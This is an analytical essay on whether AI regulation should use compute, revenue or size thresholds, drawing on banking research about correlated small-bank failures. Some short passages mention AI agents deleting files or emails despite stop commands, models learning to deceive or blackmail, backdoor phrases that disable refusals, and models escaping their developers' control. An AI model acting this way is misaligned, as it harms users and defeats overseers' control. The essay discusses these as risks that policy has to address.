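Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often do better when they have more time to work on a problem. A training threshold doesn't count the extra calculations, which happen each time someone asks a question. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Real models have shown the same pattern. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. They think the mini models are unlikely to have crossed 10^26 training operations.

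Developers build these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This happens during post-training, which once used about 1 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. The state laws count this later training, but if reinforcement learning adds more ability per calculation than the earlier stage, two models with the same total compute can have very different abilities.

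Through distillation, a small model can gain much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost by training on the large model's outputs. The small model's own training run may be tiny, even though its abilities depend on an enormous one. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely or removing those that matter least.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with fewer calculations, so any fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. The Center for Data Innovation also cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 calculations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of systems could then cover hundreds while missing some efficient models that are just as capable. The projections count models rather than companies, so they don't show how many small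 developers would face new duties.

Lawmakers also have to decide which calculations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. And if a developer uses a very large model to discover a more efficient design, lawmakers would have to decide whether a smaller model built on that design also counts as crossing the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose methods that kept their totals low.

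Even so, many who point out these weaknesses would keep compute thresholds for a limited purpose. Bommasani and colleagues think the thresholds may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. In its comments on their draft, LawAI, a legal research organisation, called compute an "excellent initial filter" and recommended complementing it with capability tests. Regulators would still need another way to reach the models that the filter misses.

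### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which depends on whether their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

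The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the model's results on capability tests, and its reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having a high impact on the EU market. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed.

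The annex criteria that Bommasani and colleagues list do not include the developer's revenue or headcount. A ten-person company could owe the same duties as Google if its model were capable enough or enough businesses relied on it. But the Commission must first learn about the model and gather enough evidence to act. If it goes by the number of users, it can act only after release, and by then people may already have copied an open-weight model.

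The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to go further and provide a way to replace compute with another measure, in case it stops being useful at any threshold.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The choice of threshold became a public argument in Washington in October 2026. Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating to members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the bill the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations still marked the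 frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks had reason to question the number, which is a tenth of the one in the state laws. But the proposal behind the draft also tested the developer's size. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework that would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

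Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft kept both parts of the test, a start-up could train a model above 10^25 and remain exempt until it had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. More companies would reach those figures as the industry grew, but most of Silicon Valley seems unlikely to. Sacks's warning would make more sense if the draft placed some duties on every developer above 10^25, as the state laws do for those above 10^26.

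Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the company's proposals in similar terms in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or spending level.

The framework's financial test fixes two problems with the state laws. It counts only revenue from AI, so a retailer's shop sales don't matter. Its spending condition would also cover a well-funded company with few customers. But the framework would still miss a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less training compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

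Safety advocates complained instead that the draft would do too little to the companies it covered. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would override state frontier AI laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

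### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could avoid the problems with compute by referring directly to what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act also defines frontier models by capability, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It would cover systems that combine several models as well as single models, which partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that two models might be more dangerous together than either is alone.

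Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that such a law would reward developers for not testing. They consider this especially harmful because the public gets much of what it knows about AI risks from the largest developers, and they expect that to continue even if independent testing expands greatly.

The objection is somewhat weaker if someone other than the developer does the testing. Warner's bill would require developers to give the federal government access to covered models, and a government tester has less reason to avoid bad news. But the requirement applies only to models the bill already covers, so somebody must first know, or at least suspect, that a model has the relevant abilities.

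Timing is another difficulty. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A law that applied only after someone had confirmed the danger would come too late to govern the model's training.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using compute or spending to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable to place certain duties on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, provided that lawmakers write the trigger cautiously. However, a cheap but capable model could still go untested if its developer fell below the compute or spending threshold.

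### Regulating the use

Supporters of use-based regulation want rules to focus less on how a developer builds a model and more on what people do with it. A student might use a model to summarise an article, while a hospital uses the same model to decide which patients to treat first. The hospital's use can do far more harm, and its patients face much the same danger whether the model came from a large company or a start-up. Supporters also argue that this approach leaves developers free to experiment.

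Several states already have laws that regulate how AI is used. The Center for Data Innovation points to Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions and to changes in Illinois's Human Rights Act. These address harms such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data, which the frontier AI laws were not designed to prevent. The Center treats them as a separate layer of regulation, so a legislature could adopt both kinds of law.

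Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules can deal with the most serious frontier risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users will probably be unable to detect or fix the problem. They may even be victims themselves, for instance if the model tries to blackmail them. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses of a technology that may create new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity.

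They also argue that use-based rules can burden far more companies than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance or other services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that they included minor steps towards a final choice. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement, and using a language model to help draft the job description could also have fallen under the bill.

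This is a good argument against HB 1709 and the bills in other states that shared its framework, but a narrower law could apply only to final decisions about hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about deception is harder to answer by redrafting the law, because it concerns dangers that the user can't control. The better approach therefore depends on the harm. An employer can check whether its hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but it can't inspect the training of the model behind the tool.

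Use-based laws can have size thresholds too. HB 1709 exempted business users that the federal government classifies as small businesses. An applicant rejected by a biased tool would have had less protection at a small company than at a large one, even if both used the same tool.

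## The case that small firms can be dangerous together

HB 1709 would have exempted each small business separately, even if thousands of them had used the same flawed hiring tool. Most size thresholds also apply to one firm at a time, which is reasonable as long as small firms' failures don't add up to a large one. Economists who study banking describe a problem they call "too many to fail," in which many small firms failing together can do as much damage, and force the same rescue, as one large failure.

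The name is a play on "too big to fail", the label for banks that governments feel they can't allow to collapse. After the 2008 crisis, many commentators wanted to break up the biggest banks so that no single failure would force a government into a bailout. The economist Kenneth Rogoff objected in 2010 that a crisis hitting many medium-sized banks at once would put governments under just as much pressure. *Does Size Matter?* (Dávila and Walther, 2017), a study of bailouts, opens with his remark.

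### Why banks might choose to fail together

The standard model comes from *Too many to fail*, a Bank of England working paper (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007). Two banks each take deposits and lend to one of two industries. They succeed or fail together if they lend to the same industry, and their results are independent if they don't. The choice of industry doesn't change either bank's own chance of failing, only how often both fail at once.

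In a system with two banks, if one fails, the regulator sells it to the other. The surviving bank knows how to run a bank, so the failed bank's business keeps its value. The survivor also gets a bargain, because it only has to match the offer of investors from outside banking, who would earn less from the same loans. If both banks fail, no bank is left to buy them, so the regulator must either sell them to the outside investors, who will waste part of their value, or rescue them and give up the proceeds of a sale. Rescue is the better choice if the outsiders would waste enough of the banks' value.

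Bankers foresee this before they lend. A bank that lends to a different industry from its rival gets a chance to buy that rival cheaply if the rival fails. If both lend to the same industry, one won't fail without the other, and they will be rescued. When the rescue is worth more to the owners than the chance to buy a rival cheaply, both banks choose the same industry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bank has $100 million in insured deposits and a 10 percent chance of failing. A bank that stays in business can expect $50 million in future profit if bankers run it, but only $40 million if outsiders do. A surviving bank can therefore pay $40 million for a business worth $50 million to it, gaining $10 million. Suppose also that each dollar the government must raise at short notice costs society an extra 20 cents, because sudden taxes and borrowing disrupt the economy.

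If both banks fail, selling one to outsiders wastes $10 million of future profit. Rescuing it means giving up $40 million in sale proceeds, which costs society $8 million at 20 cents per dollar. The regulator therefore rescues both. It can demand shares in return, but suppose owners left with less than half of their bank would choose bad projects that benefit them personally. The regulator then takes no more than half, so each bank's owners keep at least $25 million in expected profit.

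| Outcome | Chance if industries differ | Chance if industries match | Bank A's expected future profit | Extra cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 81% | 90% | $50 million | None |
| Only A survives | 9% | 0% | $60 million | $12 million |
| Only B survives | 9% | 0% | None | $12 million |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% | $25 million | $40 million |

Bank A's average profit, weighted by probability, is $46.15 million if the banks choose different industries and $47.5 million if they choose the same one. Bank B faces the same figures, so both choose the same industry. The average number of failures doesn't change, but a double failure becomes ten times as likely. Because a double failure costs more than three times as much as a single one, the expected cost to society rises from $2.56 million to $4 million.

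The regulator would do better if banks believed it would never rescue them. They would then choose different industries, and the expected cost to society would fall to $2.6 million. But once both banks have failed, selling them to outsiders would cost society $44 million, which is $4 million more than rescuing them. The bankers know the regulator could save that $4 million by breaking its promise, so they don't believe it. Economists call a no-rescue policy like this time-inconsistent.

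Acharya and Yorulmazer then make one bank much larger than the other and find that the small bank tries to copy the large bank's lending, while the large bank tries to lend differently. The large bank can buy the small one if it fails, but the small bank can't afford to buy the large one, so it gains nothing from being the only survivor. The regulator also has to deal with the large bank's failure whatever happens to the small one, but it rescues the small bank only if the large one has failed too.

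Some history fits this prediction. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta, who found that regional American banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. They also cite research by Brown and Dinç on 21 emerging markets, where governments were slower to close or take over a failing bank when other banks were weak. But they acknowledge that no direct evidence connects rescues of this kind to herding. Bankers may also copy each other for other reasons. For example, a manager is easier to forgive for losing money when everyone else does too.

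### Ten small banks or one large one

*Too Correlated to Fail*, a 2014 policy paper by Chari and Christopher Phelan for the Minneapolis Fed, applies the idea to limits on bank size. If a government replaces a large bank with many small ones, and each holds a scaled-down copy of the large bank's loans, an economic shock that would have ruined the large bank will ruin all the small ones. The total loss is the same, and so is the government's reason to step in.

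Chari and Phelan also give an example in which banks can buy mortgages in New York or Florida. There is a 5 percent chance that house prices collapse in New York, a 5 percent chance that they collapse in Florida, and a 90 percent chance of neither. In a collapse, 30 percent of that state's borrowers default instead of the usual 10 percent. The government covers all failed mortgages if more than a quarter of the total fail. If every bank splits its money evenly between the states, no more than 20 percent of mortgages can fail, so the government never bails the banks out.

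Now suppose every other bank has put all its money into New York. A bank that joins them is no worse off for it if New York collapses, because the government covers everyone's losses. If Florida collapses, the bank does better than one that had split its money, since it has no Florida mortgages and the government won't help. Each bank therefore has good reason to stay in New York with the others. But if all the others split their money, a bank has no reason to do otherwise, so in this example bailouts make herding possible but not inevitable.

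Chari and Phelan argue that regulators should ask what could threaten a large share of the system's assets, and whether each bank's behaviour adds to that danger. Regulators can't answer either question by looking at a bank's size.

Dávila and Walther accept much of this but still find a reason to worry more about large banks. They compare ten banks of size one with one bank of size ten, in a model designed to make failure equally costly in both cases. Losses are proportional to size, and the government cares about the total loss, no matter which banks caused it. Any bailout goes to all banks in proportion to their assets.

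The difference arises earlier, when banks decide how much to borrow. The more the banks have borrowed in total, the larger the bailout the government will choose in a crisis. A tiny bank can't noticeably change that total, so it takes the size of the bailout as given. A large bank can make the bailout more generous by borrowing more, which gives it an extra reason to borrow. Small banks then expect a more generous bailout, so they borrow more too, and the large bank responds by borrowing still more.

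Dávila and Walther estimate the effect using American data from 1990 to 2013. Without rules to counteract it, raising the five largest banks' share of assets from 50 to 70 percent would raise banks' overall debt from 90.1 to 93.6 percent of their assets. They find that capital requirements, which limit borrowing directly, should be the same for large and small banks, but that if the regulator taxes borrowing instead, large banks should pay an extra 0.4 cents per dollar of debt.

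In these models, breaking up a large bank doesn't remove the danger if the pieces make the same bets, but a large bank still has an incentive that ten separate small ones lack. In both models with banks of different sizes, small banks base their choices on the large bank's, so a regulator that wants to predict what small banks will do has to watch the large banks too.

### The record of small-bank crises

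Kress and Turk (2020), in *Too Many to Fail*, claim that every American banking crisis before 2008 consisted exclusively of many small banks failing at once. For most of the country's history, banks were small and rarely had branches. They failed in waves in 1819, 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, and again during the Great Depression and the 1980s.

Their explanation applies even if bankers aren't seeking a rescue. Community banks, usually defined as those with less than $10 billion in assets, tend to make the same kinds of loans, such as commercial property, small business and farm loans. A slump in one of these markets therefore hurts many of them at once. When one fails, depositors at similar banks may rush to withdraw their money, especially those with more than the $250,000 the government insures. A community bank may also have only a few owners, who can pay themselves special dividends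 when they see trouble coming, leaving the bank with less capital to absorb its losses.

Between 2008 and 2013, 489 American banks failed, and Kress and Turk count 480 of them as community banks. Loans for commercial property and apartment buildings were the best predictor of failure among small banks. Small banks with many single-family mortgages, the loans that ruined Wall Street firms, were more likely to stay healthy. Resolving the 480 community banks cost the deposit insurer about $47 billion.

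Kress and Turk think the indirect costs were much larger. In 2011, community banks held only 14 percent of the industry's assets but 46 percent of its small loans to farms and businesses. They often base these loans on personal knowledge of the borrower, which a large bank can't easily take over. A neighbouring community bank may serve the customers of one that fails, but if most of the banks in a region are in trouble, a sound local business may be unable to borrow.

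They therefore oppose a 2018 law that relaxed capital, liquidity and supervision rules for community banks. They expect risky lending to move to wherever the rules are weakest, so looser rules for small banks would attract the risks that regulators had pushed out of large ones. They would repeal the law, watch banks just below the $10 billion threshold more closely, and test the community bank sector as a whole for shared weaknesses. They also reject the common view that the rules introduced after 2008 overburdened small banks.

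Some of their historical figures need correcting. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, has published histories of all three crises since 1930.

| Period | Kress and Turk | FDIC histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | About 6,000 banks collapsed | 4,000 banks suspended operations |
| The 1930s | 9,000 failures by the end of the decade | 9,096 suspensions from 1930 to 1933, and nine failures in 1934 |
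| 1980s crisis, savings and loans | 1,300 failures | About 1,310 from 1980 to mid-1995 |
| 1980s crisis, traditional banks | 3,000 failures | Just over 2,900 failures and rescues from 1980 to 1994, including savings and loans |
| 2008–2013 | 489 failures, nine of them not community banks | 489 failures, nine of them above $10 billion in assets |

The total for the Depression is about right, but the figure for 1933 is one and a half times the FDIC's. The FDIC's yearly totals also include some banks that later reopened. The failures also included one of the country's largest banks, the Bank of United States, in 1930.

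For the 1980s, Kress and Turk count 4,300 failures, made up of 1,300 savings and loans, or "thrifts", which mostly made home loans, and 3,000 traditional banks. The thrift figure is consistent with FDIC sources. The yearly totals in the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* add up to 563 failures from 1980 to 1988, and an article in the FDIC's journal counts another 747 between 1989 and mid-1995. But according to the FDIC's *Bank Supervision*, a chapter in its history of the 2008 crisis, slightly more than 2,900 banks and thrifts combined failed or needed a federal rescue between 1980 and 1994. The total of 4,300 therefore probably counts the thrifts twice.

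Kress and Turk also put the cost of the 1980s failures to federal agencies at $360 billion. That figure deserves caution. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* reports that published estimates for the savings and loans alone ranged from less than $100 billion to $500 billion. These corrections don't change the basic pattern, which is that twice in one century, thousands of mostly small institutions failed within a few years of each other.

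### What the large banks did in 2008

Counting failures is a poor way to measure damage. The nine largest banks that failed between 2008 and 2013, including Washington Mutual with $307 billion in assets, were fewer than 2 percent of all failures but caused 35 percent of the deposit insurance fund's losses, according to the FDIC. The count also leaves out large banks that the government kept open. Another FDIC study classes Citibank in 2008 and Bank of America in 2009 as systemic failures, although neither closed.

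The insurance fund's losses were a small part of the damage. The FDIC describes two overlapping crises. A financial crisis in 2008 and 2009 threatened large institutions of all kinds, and in a banking crisis that lasted until 2013, most of the banks that failed were community banks. The banking crisis cost the insurance fund about $73 billion. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG, and the Treasury eventually put $189.5 billion into the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The FDIC cites estimates that the financial crisis and recession cost the American economy more than $10 trillion.

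Nobody can neatly divide that $10 trillion between large and small firms, and part of it must come from loans that failing community banks stopped making. But when credit markets froze in the autumn of 2008, most of the small banks that later failed were still open, so it is hard to see them as the main cause.

Kress and Turk reply that the community banks would have failed anyway. They argue that construction was already collapsing before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and that few small banks dealt directly with Wall Street. The FDIC's account suggests a closer connection between small banks and large firms. Loans for land and construction grew from 4 to 15 percent of small banks' lending between 1996 and 2006. The builders who borrowed this money needed home buyers, many of whom depended on risky mortgages that investment banks, large thrifts and other big firms helped to finance. In Atlanta,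 demand for vacant building lots collapsed in 2007, shortly after the supply of these mortgages dried up. The FDIC says small banks, builders and supervisors found it hard to see how much the banks and builders depended on that supply.

Kress and Turk also concede, in a footnote, that earlier rescues may have stopped large banks from causing wider crises. The government stepped in when Franklin National failed in 1974 and when Continental Illinois got into trouble in 1984. So the lack of large-bank crises before 2008 is weak evidence that large banks were harmless. The history supports regulating small banks with their shared risks in mind, but it gives little support for regulating large banks less strictly.

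### The same argument for AI

The worry about AI is that hundreds of small developers, each exempt because of its size, could together do as much harm as one large developer. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey came close to this argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They warned that as financial firms adopt deep learning, the technology behind today's AI models, they may become more uniform and interconnected, and the financial system more fragile. But they were writing about financial firms that use AI, not small companies that develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about dangerous capabilities spreading to many smaller developers, which is a different concern because each of those developers' models might be dangerous by itself.

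The full banking argument combines shared exposure, damage that rises faster than the number of failures, and an expected rescue. AI has a clear counterpart to the shared exposure, a partial one to the faster-rising damage, and only a speculative one to the rescue.

Small AI developers share a risk when they build on the same base model. If a thousand start-ups fine-tune one model and it has a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals, many of their products may inherit it. Researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. Start-ups have a reason to share a base model even if they don't expect a rescue, because using a good one is much cheaper than training their own. They resemble the community banks that depended on larger firms for a supply of mortgages. A regulator might therefore reduce the danger most easily by dealing with the company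 that made the base model. Size thresholds would help if that company is large, but thousands of products could also be built on a model below the compute thresholds, like DeepSeek's V3.

Damage rises faster than the number of failures when each failure uses up something that would have limited the damage from the next. Each bank failure, for example, shrinks the supply of healthy banks that can buy failed ones and lend to their customers. Some AI failures would have a similar effect. A hospital whose triage software stops working can borrow staff or send patients elsewhere, but it can do neither if every hospital in the region loses its software on the same morning. Other harms just add up. A thousand chatbots that give bad tax advice may do about a thousand times as much harm as one, whether or not they all give it on the same day.

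For some of the worst harms, a shared flaw could be less dangerous than many separate ones. Suppose that each of 20 developers has a 10 percent chance of releasing a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, and that one such model is enough for a determined attacker. If the developers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If they all inherit the same strengths and weaknesses from one base model, the chance is 10 percent. The large number of developers is still a problem in the independent case, because each one adds another chance of a dangerous release. Correlation matters most when the harm comes from many systems failing at once, as in the banking models.

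Expected rescue is the weakest part of the comparison. Governments rescue banks to protect depositors and the supply of credit, and small AI developers have no obvious reason to expect the same treatment. Regulators might still be lenient in another way. Suppose officials discovered a serious flaw in a base model that thousands of businesses relied on, and could suspend it, as ARI's proposed federal law would let them do for 72 hours. Suspending it might shut down clinics, shops and public services, so officials might leave it running while the developer looked for a fix. This is an inference from models of banking, not an observation of how AI regulators behave.

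If the inference is right, a small developer would have one more reason to choose the most popular base model, though probably a minor one next to price and quality. A bank in Chari and Phelan's example has a similar reason to follow the others into New York. The effect could matter more for the company that makes the base model. Like the large bank in Dávila and Walther's model, it would know that its decisions could change how the government responds, and it might take less care if it expected leniency. The government would be lenient because many businesses depend on the company's model. A developer that gives its weights away could have many such businesses and very little revenue.

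## Does harm grow with the developer's size?

The best-known argument for size thresholds is that larger firms do more harm. A popular free model from a developer with hardly any revenue would be an exception. Economists have tested this argument on banks, using data from real crises. There is much less evidence on AI developers, and their size affects the harm they do in different ways than a bank's size does.

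### Bank size and systemic risk

In *Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, a discussion note for the International Monetary Fund, Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong (2014) studied how 370 listed banks in 52 countries, each with at least $10 billion in assets, fared in the financial crisis. They compared the banks' characteristics in 2006 with their performance between July 2007 and December 2008, when their share prices fell by 45 percent on average. A bank five times as large as another had a return about 7 percentage points lower. Among banks with more than $50 billion in assets, size by itself made no clear difference, but low capital did.

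A fall in a bank's share price mainly hurts its owners. Laeven and colleagues estimated the danger to everyone else using SRISK, the dollar amount of capital a bank would lack if the index of US financial shares fell by 40 percent in six months. A shortfall at one bank does more damage when other banks are short of capital too. The estimates imply that doubling a bank's assets added about $3.7 billion to its shortfall in the full sample, and about $10 billion among banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The average shortfall was $6 billion.

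The higher figure for large banks doesn't by itself show that harm rises faster than size. Doubling a $200 billion bank adds ten times as many dollars of assets as doubling a $20 billion bank, so it would add more to the shortfall even if every bank's shortfall were the same share of its assets. SRISK is also calculated partly from size, so the two are bound to be related. And SRISK measures missing capital, which is only a rough guide to the losses of a builder who can't get a loan.

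*The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Lorenc and Zhang, 2018), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that stress at the largest 1 percent of banks reduced the growth of gross domestic product. Stress at the largest 0.15 percent reduced quarterly growth by more than three times as much. In a country with 6,000 banks, these groups would be the top 60 and the top nine. The nine largest American banks are many times bigger than a typical member of the top 60, so this difference doesn't show that harm rises faster than size.

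How fast harm grows with size affects which rules should be stricter for large banks. If a bank ten times as large does exactly ten times the harm, one large failure is as bad as ten small ones. A rule whose cost also grows with size, such as a minimum capital ratio, could then reasonably be the same for large and small banks. Harm would have to rise faster than size to justify a higher ratio on these grounds. But a rule that costs every bank about the same, such as a duty to write an emergency plan, prevents up to ten times as much harm at the large bank for the same money, so it makes sense to apply it there first. If the cost of an AI safety framework is also mostly fixed, harm that grows in proportion to size is enough to support requiring one only from large developers.

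Harm from banks may rise faster than their size. A large bank is hard to replace, and its failure could cause panic. Laeven and colleagues point out that large banks also often lend to smaller ones, and that a rescue might cost more per dollar as it gets bigger. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither study measures how much they add to the harm.

A large bank could still pose less expected harm than a small one if it were far less likely to fail. Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2023), in *Survival of the Biggest*, collected the balance sheets of more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. Small banks were more likely to fail or be absorbed by others in crises. But the five largest banks in each country tended to take more risk beforehand and lose more of their shareholders' equity. Government rescues may partly explain why they survived anyway, so their low failure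 rate is weak evidence that they were safe.

Even for banks, systemic risk depends on more than size. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Systemic importance*, found that size helped to approximate three measures of a bank's importance to the system, and that its lending to and borrowing from other banks added useful information. Money and Banking's *Size is overrated* goes further, arguing that balance-sheet size is a weak indicator except for the very largest institutions. Laeven and colleagues found that large banks added more to systemic risk when they had less capital, fewer deposits and more trading and other market-based business. The market-based banks were no riskier individually, but they were more likely to get into trouble together.

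### Why insolvency is a poor model for AI harm

A bank's accounts give a rough measure of how much outsiders could lose. If a bank with $1 billion in deposits fails, its depositors can't lose more than $1 billion, though the failure may cause losses elsewhere. An AI developer's accounts give no similar measure, because a company with $1 million in revenue might release a model that helps someone do $10 billion of damage.

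A bank's capital directly makes the bank safer because it absorbs losses. A developer with more cash can pay for better testing and compensate more victims, but holding the cash doesn't make its model safer. The developer may even be most profitable when the most people are exposed to a flaw in the model.

A profitable developer can harm outsiders in at least four ways. A customer might misuse the model, for example to plan a cyberattack. The model might make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, while doing an ordinary job. A thief might steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. Or the model might act against its developer's wishes and get into systems it was not supposed to reach.

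A developer's size affects the risks of ordinary mistakes, theft and loss of control differently. More customers mean more ordinary mistakes. A thief wants a capable model whether or not it has customers. A rich developer is a more attractive target but can also pay for better security. An uncontrolled model can do harm before its developer has sold anything. It is therefore more useful to ask what makes a model harmful, and then how closely each factor is related to the developer's size.

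### Four drivers of AI harm

The harm a developer's models can do depends mainly on how capable they are, how many people use them, how much they can do without supervision, and how good the safeguards are. The ratings below are rough judgements of how closely each factor tracks the usual measures of developer size.

| Driver | Revenue | Research spending | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Loosely | Closely at the frontier, loosely behind it | Loosely |
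| Number of users | Closely for paid services, hardly at all for free or open-weight models | Loosely | Loosely |
| Autonomy and access | Hardly at all | Closely for the developer's own agents, hardly at all for customers' agents | Hardly at all |
| Safeguards | Loosely | Loosely | Loosely |

A developer's spending is the best guide to its capability because money buys chips and experiments. But other developers can copy a discovery for less than it cost to make. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several ways this can happen: researchers gossip, move to laboratories with less computing power, or reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help another developer reproduce it.

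Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model that Axios described as a rival to the leading ones. If dangerous abilities spread this quickly, a spending threshold can cover the first companies to develop them but will miss many that follow.

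Arcee AI is a better example of a small developer than Moonshot, which is hardly tiny. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* reports that Arcee had 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million when it committed $20 million to a single training run in early 2026. On a generous count, that is a tenth of the research spending needed to reach even a $200 million threshold, and a fiftieth of the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. Arcee shows that a small team can train a powerful model, but not that it can match the best ones.

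Revenue is a better guide to the number of users, at least when they pay, but it also depends on price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that for many routine tasks, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. At that ratio, a developer with $10 million in revenue could handle as many routine tasks as one with $500 million. The first developer would be far below the states' revenue threshold, even if just as many people relied on its model.

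How autonomously an AI system can act depends largely on whoever sets it up. An agent, a model that can take actions through other software, can delete a person's emails only if someone has given it access to them. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists reports of a GPT-5.6 Sol agent from OpenAI deleting most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory, and of an agent called OpenClaw trying to delete a Meta research director's emails despite commands to stop. Another report describes an assistant from the start-up Instinct summarising emails it had retained after its access to a Google account ended. The damage in such cases depends on what the agent can access, and a small company's agent may have access to as much as a large company's.

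Large developers can afford better safeguards, but some don't have them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, came fourth. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and it probably didn't shrink enough to explain the drop. Money does seem to help with some things. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. The index covers only prominent companies, so it can't show whether small developers are more careless than large ones.

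*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, based on revenue, market value or headcount. It rates such a threshold as relatively easy to measure but "not a good proxy for risk".

### Two developers with equally capable models

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the drivers combine. Suppose a mass-market developer has 500 million users and a small developer has 50,000. Their models are equally capable, but the small developer is ten times as careless.

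If an everyday accident costs the victim $10,000, and one in 100,000 of the large developer's users has one each year, that makes 5,000 accidents costing $50 million. If the small developer is ten times as careless, one in 10,000 of its users has an accident each year, which makes five accidents costing $50,000. The small developer would have to be 10,000 times as careless as the large one to do the same damage.

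Suppose ten people each make one serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The large developer's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts and the small developer's stop 90 percent. The chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10 percent (1 − 0.99^10) if all ten go to the large developer, and about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10) if they all go to the small one.

Finally, each developer tests its models as autonomous agents. The large developer runs a million tests a year, and each has a one in 10 million chance of ending in a serious break-in at another company. The small developer runs 10,000 tests, each with a one in a million chance.

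| Harm in one year | Mass-market developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday accidents | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Chance that at least one of ten attackers gets help, if all ten choose this developer | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of at least one serious break-in during testing | 10% | 1% |

Whether harm from misuse grows with the developer's size depends on how attackers choose a model. If they chose as ordinary users do, nearly all would go to the large developer, and the small one would add little danger. But people who want a weapon have a strong reason to look for the model with the weakest safeguards. They need only one, and they may not care how many other people use it.

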